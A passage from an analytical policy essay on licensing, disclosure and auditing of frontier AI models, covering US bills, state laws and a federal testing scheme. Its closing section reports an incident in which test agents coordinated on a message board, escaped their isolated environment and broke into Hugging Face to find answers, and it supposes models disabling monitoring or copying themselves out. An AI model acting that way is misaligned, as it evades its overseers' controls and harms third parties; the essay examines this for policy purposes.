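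The FAA comparison also makes the scheme look slightly better than it should. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified.

### The June 2026 suspension

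The American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Congress had passed no licensing law or any other federal AI law, so officials must have relied on other powers.

CNA does not report what evidence the government wanted or why it let the models return. Without that information, another developer, such as Alder, could not tell whether to run more hacking tests, tighten its security or restrict its customers. The public could not tell whether Anthropic had removed a danger, officials had found none, or the two sides had simply struck a deal. A veto without a published test may stop a dangerous model, but it gives other companies no standard to prepare for.

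The episode also weakens one argument against a veto law, that American companies would be free from vetoes without it. Officials could still block a release using whatever powers they could find at the time, under whatever procedure came with those powers.

### The bills in Congress

The leading federal proposals are much weaker than drug licensing. Under them, Alder could release Heron without permission, and the government would have to step in to stop it.

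The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. If Alder had earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion, it would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures were adequate. A verifier that found them inadequate and concluded that Heron posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

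The Secretary could then order Alder to stop selling Heron, developing it or using it internally. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Each order would have to state what would end it. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. An order against Heron would normally cover modified copies and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which partly solves the problem of defining the product.

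Alder could request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). For drugs, the burden of proof is on the company instead. Alder could also challenge the order in federal court.

These rules would have settled many of the questions that the June suspension raised. They still would not guarantee a published test, because the Secretary would have to apply published methods before making a final finding only if there were any.

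The other two proposals in the table are drafts known publicly only through press reports. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Anthropic's draft reached lawmakers in October, according to CNA.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a block | Who orders it | Penalty | State law |
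|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer; a licensed verifier assesses the largest companies | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | Still in dispute | A judgement that the model is unsafe | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Not reported | Overrides state AI laws |
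| Anthropic's draft | The developer, plus evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | Overrides certain state laws, such as California's |

Anthropic's draft limits the risks that can trigger intervention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. It also forbids every other federal department from suspending a model. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost its best models for three weeks that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

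Other proposals are weaker or stronger than these. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes a plan by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing and verifying models. The overview mentions no power to block a model that does badly. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after an AI system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. The strongest proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public.

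None of these had become law by early December 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Then the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill.

The main change in the new version concerns state law. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that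 help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

She would still need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and at 259 or more in the House, where overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes if every member votes. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Bills expire with the old Congress in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Even so, the House bill, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft have a surprising amount in common. All three give the government some way to stop a model, and the known disputes are mostly about who tests it and what happens to state laws.

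### Objections to a veto

The most common complaint is delay. If Heron would earn $1 billion a year, a four-week wait would cost Alder about $77 million in sales, and the FDA's 180 days would cost about $490 million. If a four-week review made a $1 billion disaster one percentage point less likely, it would prevent $10 million of damage on average and would not be worth the wait. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the same review would prevent $1 billion of damage on average and would be well worth the wait. Lost sales are only a rough guide to what society loses, because customers could use an older model in the meantime, but defenders would also have to wait for Heron's help in finding flaws in their software.

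Supporters can reduce the delay without giving up the veto. Under *Certified Safe*, Alder and the regulator would plan the experiments during training, so Alder could begin them as soon as Heron was ready. A deadline for the regulator's decision would also help, though an agency with too few testers might then let models through because it had run out of time. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would cause no delay until the Secretary used them.

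Political abuse is a more serious worry. An official who can stop a release can punish a company for criticising the government, or extract a favour from it. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it forced the suspension. That does not show that the suspension was political, but an unexplained order invites suspicion. The FRONTIER Act provides for written reasons, expiry dates and court review. These protections are weaker at first, because the Secretary would also decide the expedited hearing, and 45 days is a long time to lose in this industry. Anthropic's draft would be safer, since it puts a judge between the Commerce Department and the company.

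A government could also abuse a veto by not using it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, but the Secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. If the model belonged to a political ally, the Secretary might do nothing. Neither a hearing nor a court would help the public, because there would be no order to review. In that case, a duty to publish evidence would do more good than a veto, because journalists and voters could at least see what the Secretary had ignored.

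Critics also suspect that licensing protects big companies from small ones. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation, and executives seldom ask for rules they expect to lose from. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with only a few firms, so a regulator might find a small, stable group of companies convenient. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by using licensed verifiers only for companies with billions in revenue and spending. The proposal in *Certified Safe* would make it worse for a start-up with an ambitious training plan, which would need permission before it had anything to sell.

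The opposite complaint is that the American proposals set the bar so high that the government will never act. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, a verifier might find that Heron fails the standard for adequate protection because its risks outweigh its benefits. But unless the risk was also imminent, the verifier would not have to refer Heron to the Secretary, and the Secretary would have no power under the bill to stop it.

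However, the standard may be easier to meet than it sounds. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, so the Secretary could stop Heron because criminals could use it for an attack today, without evidence that any of them planned to. A court might well prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and the Secretary would then need signs that an attack was close.

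The computing threshold is a clearer defect. The Commerce Department could raise it above 10²⁶ operations but could not lower it. If better methods let a developer train a model as capable as Heron with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, however dangerous it was.

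## The case for disclosure and checking without a pass mark

Any number that lawmakers write into a gate can go out of date, as the 10²⁶ threshold may. Suppose that in 2026 Congress had banned the release of any model that solved more than half of Alder's 40 hacking exercises. By 2028 every good programming model might solve more than half, including the ones that hospitals and banks use to find security flaws in their own software. Or researchers might have discovered that the exercises measured the wrong skill. Either way, Congress would have to pass another law to change the rule.

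People who favour disclosure therefore don't want the law to set a pass mark. They want it to require each developer to write its own rules, follow them, and publish enough about the results for others to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

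### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act before they understand the risks may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be seriously harmed in the meantime.

The proposed solution is a law that produces evidence. Because developers have much of the expertise, they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The phrase for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a state working group wrote before the legislature passed the law.

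Letting developers choose their own tests could help lawmakers learn which tests predict harm. Suppose Alder counts the hacking exercises its model solves, Birch measures how much its model speeds up a professional hacker, and a third company measures how much its model helps a beginner. After two years of incidents, lawmakers might find that only Birch's measure had predicted them, and could then write that measure into law. If Congress had required every company to use Alder's exercises in 2026, lawmakers would have had much less to compare.

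This approach works only if companies describe their tests in enough detail to compare, and if there are incidents small enough to survive and learn from. Some such incidents have now happened. Singer and colleagues mention models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Officials may learn a lot about hacking from these incidents, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

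Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, distrusts licensing and reaches a similar position. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body to handle, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on that body. He doesn't want to leave the companies alone either, and thinks private organisations could do much of the checking of their safety claims.

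Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, under which companies must disclose their risks and investors decide whether to buy the shares. The comparison is useful partly for the differences it reveals. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts examined by an outside auditor, and California and New York have no equivalent requirement for AI. Also, an investor who ignores a warning loses her own money, whereas the people hurt in an attack that used Heron might never have heard of Alder.

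### California's law, duty by duty

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Illinois later adopted. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in Illinois. A start-up with rich investors and $50 million in sales would be exempt from them even if its model were as dangerous as Heron.

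The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and send the legislature its recommended changes. It could recommend a lower computing threshold if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how assessment results affect its decision to release a model, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around human oversight inside the company. The Act does not set the thresholds. Another subject is the use of outside evaluators, but a company could apparently meet this requirement by explaining that it seldom uses any.

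The developer must then comply with what it wrote. A prosecutor could easily check a promise to stop 99% of attacks against the test results, but if Alder had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the prosecutor would have to persuade a court that stopping 97% was inappropriate.

When Alder releases Heron, it must publish a report. Every frontier developer has to state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, but only large developers have to add the summaries of risk assessments that Illinois also requires. A summary may not include enough detail for anyone to check it. If Alder reported that Heron solved 55% of its hacking exercises, an outside researcher would learn something, but she could not repeat the test without the exercises, software tools and instructions that Alder's testers used. The Act does not require Alder to supply those. If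 Alder blacks out trade secrets or security details, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers often use a model internally before they sell it, and a release report comes too late to cover that period. California's SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so officials could learn in January that Heron had tried to disable its monitoring, while customers might not find out until the release report in spring, if at all.

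Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition is narrow. It covers four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if this results in death or injury;
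- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, Alder would not have to report that thieves had copied Heron's weights if nobody had yet been harmed. The database break-ins that Singer and colleagues mention would probably not count either, unless they hurt someone, did enormous damage or involved deceiving the developer. A law meant to gather evidence about AI risks therefore misses many of the small incidents that officials could learn from with the least harm done. The Carnegie report says that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

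The last main duty concerns whistleblowers. Suppose one of Alder's safety testers knows that the safeguards stopped 97% of attacks and reads in the published report that they stopped 99%. She can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and Alder may not punish her for it. If Alder dismisses her and she sues, she has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. Alder then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and give whoever used it monthly updates. They must share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter, but not with anyone accused in them.

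These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An Alder salesman who saw the same false figure would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The new protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides very little verification. It says the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company is obeying its framework and will have to depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

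The text of the law mostly supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the attorney general can sue large developers. But the Act gives no official a right to test Heron or to inspect Alder's files on a routine visit. The attorney general can subpoena documents before he sues, but without a tip or a news story he might never think to ask for Alder's. California therefore relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report, and its best check may be a conscientious employee.

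### New York and Illinois

New York began with a more ambitious bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer call the remaining differences between the two states' laws minor but meaningful, and think the convergence matters more.

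An early version of the RAISE Act required outside audits. The final version has no audit requirement or whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes, though it kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

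Illinois restored outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to judge whether it has "substantially complied" with its framework and with the law's publication requirements. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly entitles the auditor to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read the files on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

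Heron's safeguards stopped 485 attacks, ten fewer than Alder's own rule required. If Alder's summary left that number out, the public in California would learn it only through a leak. In Illinois, the auditor could find it in the test files, and she would have to describe any material deviation in her report, with Alder's explanation. Alder would then have 30 days to publish the report with redactions and send a copy to the attorney general.

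| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |

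California and Illinois let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if state officials have designated it as equivalent or stricter. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, so developers could not use a weak federal rule to avoid audits unless Congress overrode the state law.

### The federal voluntary scheme

The federal government has chosen to cooperate with AI companies, at least officially. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the government, announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models for national security and public safety tests. By early June the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Trump signs executive order asking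 for access to new AI models*.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Officials had become worried about cyberattacks after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of early access to such models. Many companies wanted less, and under the final order the government asks for up to 30.

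According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a developer that chooses to take part submits its model for evaluation. Agencies measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and if it scores above a threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government can then use it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The order also states that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence, so Alder could decline to take part and release Heron anyway.

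Alder might hesitate to do so, however. The suspension of Anthropic's models came in the same month. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write that the legal power behind it was export controls, which the Commerce Department used on national security grounds. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A company that knows officials can do this may treat an invitation to share its model as close to an order.

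The agencies had 60 days to design the framework and met the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September.

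Later that month, six companies signed what Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about supervision inside the companies. Its four layers (monitoring, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee) would give Alder several chances to notice if Heron, while working inside the company, tried to copy itself to an outside computer.

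The four layers would not miss failures independently. If they did, and each missed one failure in five, all four would miss only one failure in 625. But if the monitoring software never recorded what Heron did, the internal team, the auditor and the board might all have nothing to examine. Alder would also choose the people in every layer, including the auditor.

### Accountability when the criteria are secret

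A government can hold a developer to account using secret criteria, but the secrecy makes it very hard for the public to hold the government to account. Suppose the agencies test Heron in secret and decide it is not a covered frontier model. The officials involved know its score, so they can still question Alder in private. But customers cannot tell whether Heron scored far below the threshold or just under it. Birch, whose model the agencies did designate, cannot tell whether they treated Alder more leniently. And if criminals later use Heron in an attack, voters cannot judge whether the officials made a reasonable mistake or ignored an obvious warning.

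The usual reply is that published criteria are easier to game. Heron solved 22 of 40 exercises. If the rule covered models that solved more than half and Alder had the exact questions, it could train Heron to fail two of the exercises it had solved. Heron would then score 20 and escape the rule with nearly all its hacking ability intact. Some exercises might also contain real software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing those exercises would help attackers directly.

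This is a good reason to hide the exercises but a poor reason to hide the whole framework. Schools publish the syllabus for an exam and keep the questions secret. The agencies could likewise publish the kinds of attack they test, how much effort their testers put into elicitation, who makes the decision, and how many models they have tested and designated. Publishing the threshold would be riskier because Alder might aim to finish just below it, although that would be hard to do reliably without knowing the questions.

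If officials insisted on hiding the threshold too, they could still prove later that they had not moved it. Before testing any models, they would write the threshold in a document, add some random text so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the document. The code would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. When officials released the document years later, anyone could compute the code again and compare. That would expose an official who had raised the threshold for a friend's company, but it would not show whether the original threshold was sensible.

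### Lenient rules

The main weakness of the disclosure approach is that a company can write lenient rules and follow them. Suppose Alder's framework requires extra safeguards only for models that solve more than 90% of the hacking exercises. Heron solves 55%, so Alder releases it with weak protections and truthfully reports the score. California's attorney general could not sue Alder for breaking its framework, and an Illinois auditor could give Alder a clean report.

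The duty to comply may even encourage companies to set themselves lenient standards. Alder breaks the law if it promises to stop 99% of attacks and stops 97%, while Birch may well comply if it promises "reasonable protections" and stops 80%. Alder's lawyers might therefore suggest copying Birch's wording the next time Alder updates its framework.

Supporters answer that disclosure at least lets everyone see the leniency. Without a duty to publish, Alder could keep its 90% threshold secret. Once it is public, a journalist can compare it with a rival's 50%, a large customer can ask about it before signing a contract, and a court hearing a negligence claim after an attack can consider what more careful companies were doing. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve frameworks only because the companies had published them. Lawmakers can then turn the best published practices into minimum requirements.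 *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, already reports signs of a consensus on safety frameworks in the laws and bills of several states.

This answer is reasonable, but it depends on somebody with influence over Alder caring enough to act. Heron's customers may prefer lenient rules because they get a better model sooner, and a hospital that an attacker shuts down may not be a customer. Public embarrassment also works less well if every company is equally lenient.

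That leaves lawmakers to respond, and the three states have given themselves different ways to do so. California's yearly review of SB 53 covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the law, so the legislature would have to act on its own initiative if every framework were found too weak. Illinois's emergency agency must recommend any updates it thinks the Act needs, but its first report is not due until January 2029. New York may be able to move fastest. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and the department could perhaps use that power to require more specific frameworks without a new statute.

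## The case that gates give false assurance

Sceptics think a gate can make people feel safer without making them safer, even when the developer has strict rules and follows all of them. This challenges an assumption shared by supporters of a veto and supporters of disclosure, who disagree about who should act on Heron's test results but assume the results are worth having. Sceptics expect companies to work on improving test scores instead of reducing the danger, and they expect checking to become a formality. They also think a gate at release comes too late.

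### When the test becomes the target

Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to how much each child's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, the contractors argued that everyone had agreed to define success as a better score on that test.

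The psychologist Donald Campbell saw a general rule in cases like this, now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropological paper about auditing in British universities.

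Corrupting the number and distorting the activity are different problems. Alder could corrupt its safeguard score by training Heron to refuse the particular attacks its testers use. The score would rise from 97% to 99%, but Heron would be just as vulnerable to any other attack. Distortion can happen even if the number stays accurate, because a factory can report its output honestly and still make the wrong products. When Soviet planners set a nail factory's target by weight, it made the largest nails, and when they set the target by number, it made the smallest.

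*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the economics of distortion. A worker divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each task, based on a noisy measurement of her performance. The employer sets the bonuses to maximise the value of the work minus the cost to her of the effort and of an uncertain income.

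Suppose a teacher earns a bonus when her pupils improve at arithmetic but nothing when they become more curious, because nobody can measure curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results assume that an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task she spends it on, so she gains by moving every hour she can to arithmetic. Halving the bonus would not bring any of those hours back, because arithmetic would still pay more than curiosity. They show that the best contract can therefore be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure arithmetic perfectly. This only works if the teacher will do a reasonable amount of teaching without a bonus.

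A gate works like a bonus for working on the risks it tests. Suppose Alder has 100 units of safety effort to divide between hacking, which the gate tests, and large-scale manipulation of people, which it doesn't. Suppose also that the harm left from each risk is (100 − effort)² / 100, where effort is the number of units spent on that risk. The harm then falls from 100 with no effort to zero with all 100 units, and each unit reduces it by less than the one before.

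| | Effort on hacking | Effort on manipulation | Harm left from hacking | Harm left from manipulation | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Gate that moves effort | 80 | 20 | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Gate that adds effort | 80 | 50 | 4 | 25 | 29 |

Alder's hacking results are equally good in the last two rows, so an official who sees only those results cannot tell whether the gate has cut total harm by 42% or raised it by 36%. To pass, Alder needs another 30 units of effort on hacking. The public is better off than without the gate if Alder takes up to 17 of those units from its work on manipulation, and worse off if it takes 18 or more.

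The example is somewhat biased against gates because it starts from an even split, which is already the best way to divide 100 units between these two risks, so any change increases total harm. If Alder had been putting 10 units into hacking and 90 into manipulation, total harm would have been 82, and moving to 80 for hacking and 20 for manipulation would have reduced it to 68. A gate that only shifts effort between risks can therefore help if the company had neglected the tested risk.

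So a lot depends on whether Alder takes the extra effort from the staff who study manipulation or from the engineers building its next product. If Alder cannot release Heron until it passes, a four-week delay costs the company about $77 million in sales, which is a good reason to borrow the engineers. A company that faces only a $1 million penalty has less reason to do so.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies can add effort when they want to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security, safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend) and accepted delays to its frontier research after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. But a public embarrassment prompted these changes, and a routine test deadline might not have the same effect. A regulator could find out by asking each company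 how many people worked on each risk before and after a gate took effect.

As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. Alder could give its manipulation researchers their own managers and budget, so that they would not be pulled away when a hacking test approached. This would fail if Alder's executives could divert that budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who cannot measure work well should restrict the activities that compete with it. By analogy, if nobody can measure how manipulative Heron is, a rule that uses no score could forbid Alder to let Heron contact members of the public unsupervised.

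Corrupted numbers are a more familiar problem, and the usual defences are to use several different tests and let outsiders examine the results. An outside evaluator discovered what the Texarkana contractors were doing. A failing score also remains informative when companies are under pressure to pass, because a company that did everything it could to pass and still failed probably has a dangerous model.

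### When checking becomes a ritual

An outsider who looks only at paperwork may not help much. Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) argues that political demands for accountability led to an enormous growth in auditing, and that people now expect more from audits than audits can deliver. Organisations also change their work to make it easier to audit, sometimes for the worse.

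At Alder, for example, an auditor can quickly confirm that the head of product signed a risk assessment on 3 March, but it is much harder for her to judge whether he understood it. After a few audits, Alder's staff could learn which documents she asks for and produce excellent ones. She could then truthfully report that Alder's process has improved, even though Heron is no safer.

AI companies have changed their safety frameworks in ways that their own accounts don't make clear. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks and compared the changes with what the companies reported. Of the changes that mattered, 64% were mentioned only vaguely or not at all, and 30% were not mentioned at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

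On the strict count, the companies' accounts also omitted 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. Ordinary carelessness should lead to omitting both about equally often, so the difference fits better with a theory from sociology that organisations keep up a formal display while doing something else in practice. But the coding involved a lot of judgement. A language model did the first round, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes independently.

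Sceptics also worry that a gate can do harm even if its paperwork is accurate, because other people may check less carefully when they see a certificate. Suppose a hospital's security staff would spot 60 of every 100 dangerous models before installing them, and miss 40. Then the government introduces a gate that stops 30 of the 100. If the staff check the other 70 as carefully as before, 28 get through. If they trust the certificate and spot only 30% of what reaches them, 49 get through, which is more than with no gate. With staff this relaxed, the gate would have to stop at least 43 of the 100 to be better than no gate.

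Nobody seems to have measured whether customers or officials become less careful after a frontier model passes its tests. Failures of certified products, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, show that certificates can be wrong, but not that anyone would have been more careful without one.

The wider case against audits has a similar weakness. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses the complaint that his work "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning it chose cases because the audit had gone wrong. A collection of 20 scandals in which auditors approved the accounts does not show how many frauds auditors caught or deterred. Critics also objected that the book dealt mainly with Britain and did not explain how the effects it described came about. Power thinks his later work on how audit trails shape organisations provides an answer.

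The ritual argument is therefore a good reason to design certificates carefully, but a weak reason to stop checking. A certificate for Heron could state which version the testers examined, which dangers they did not look at, and when the certificate expires. The law could keep Alder liable for harm whether or not Heron passed, so that Alder would still have a reason to look for problems after getting its certificate. Zhu recommends making companies list every change to their frameworks. California already makes them justify material changes, but a company could justify its new approach to risk without mentioning that it had raised a threshold from 50% to 60%. Only one of the revisions Zhu traced had a marked-up copy published by the company, and that copy showed all five of the changes that mattered.

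### Dangers before release

Even an honest, careful test at release would miss anything that went wrong earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that developers and their outside testers, including METR itself, had focused too much on testing before public release. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, which mostly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

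Suppose a developer, Alder, finishes the original training of its model, Heron, in November 2027, lets its staff use the model from December, and releases it in March 2028. METR identifies three dangers in the months before release. Thieves could copy Heron's weights and use them without any safeguards. An Alder employee could use Heron for an attack, or a few executives could use it to gain power in secret. And Heron could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to an outside computer. A release test in March would come too late to prevent any of these.

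Theft is the hardest to undo. If Alder discovers that employees are misusing Heron, it can stop them by shutting off their access. But halting training and use of the model wouldn't prevent theft, because the weights could be stolen as long as Alder had them. Alder would therefore need good security before it had a model worth stealing.

Eighteen months after METR published this argument, a group of AI agents provided an example of the danger from a model's own goals. That danger might have seemed rather speculative when the argument first appeared.

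### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it reduced their safeguards. It ran them in an isolated environment without direct internet access.

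Some of the tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they set up a message board, found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might have them and broke in. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents refused to join in, and one described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

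The Texarkana problem recurred with software agents instead of contractors. Most of the agents already had the correct answers by then, because they had found an easier way to cheat. They kept going because they expected the grading software to check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI later gave these dates:

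| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
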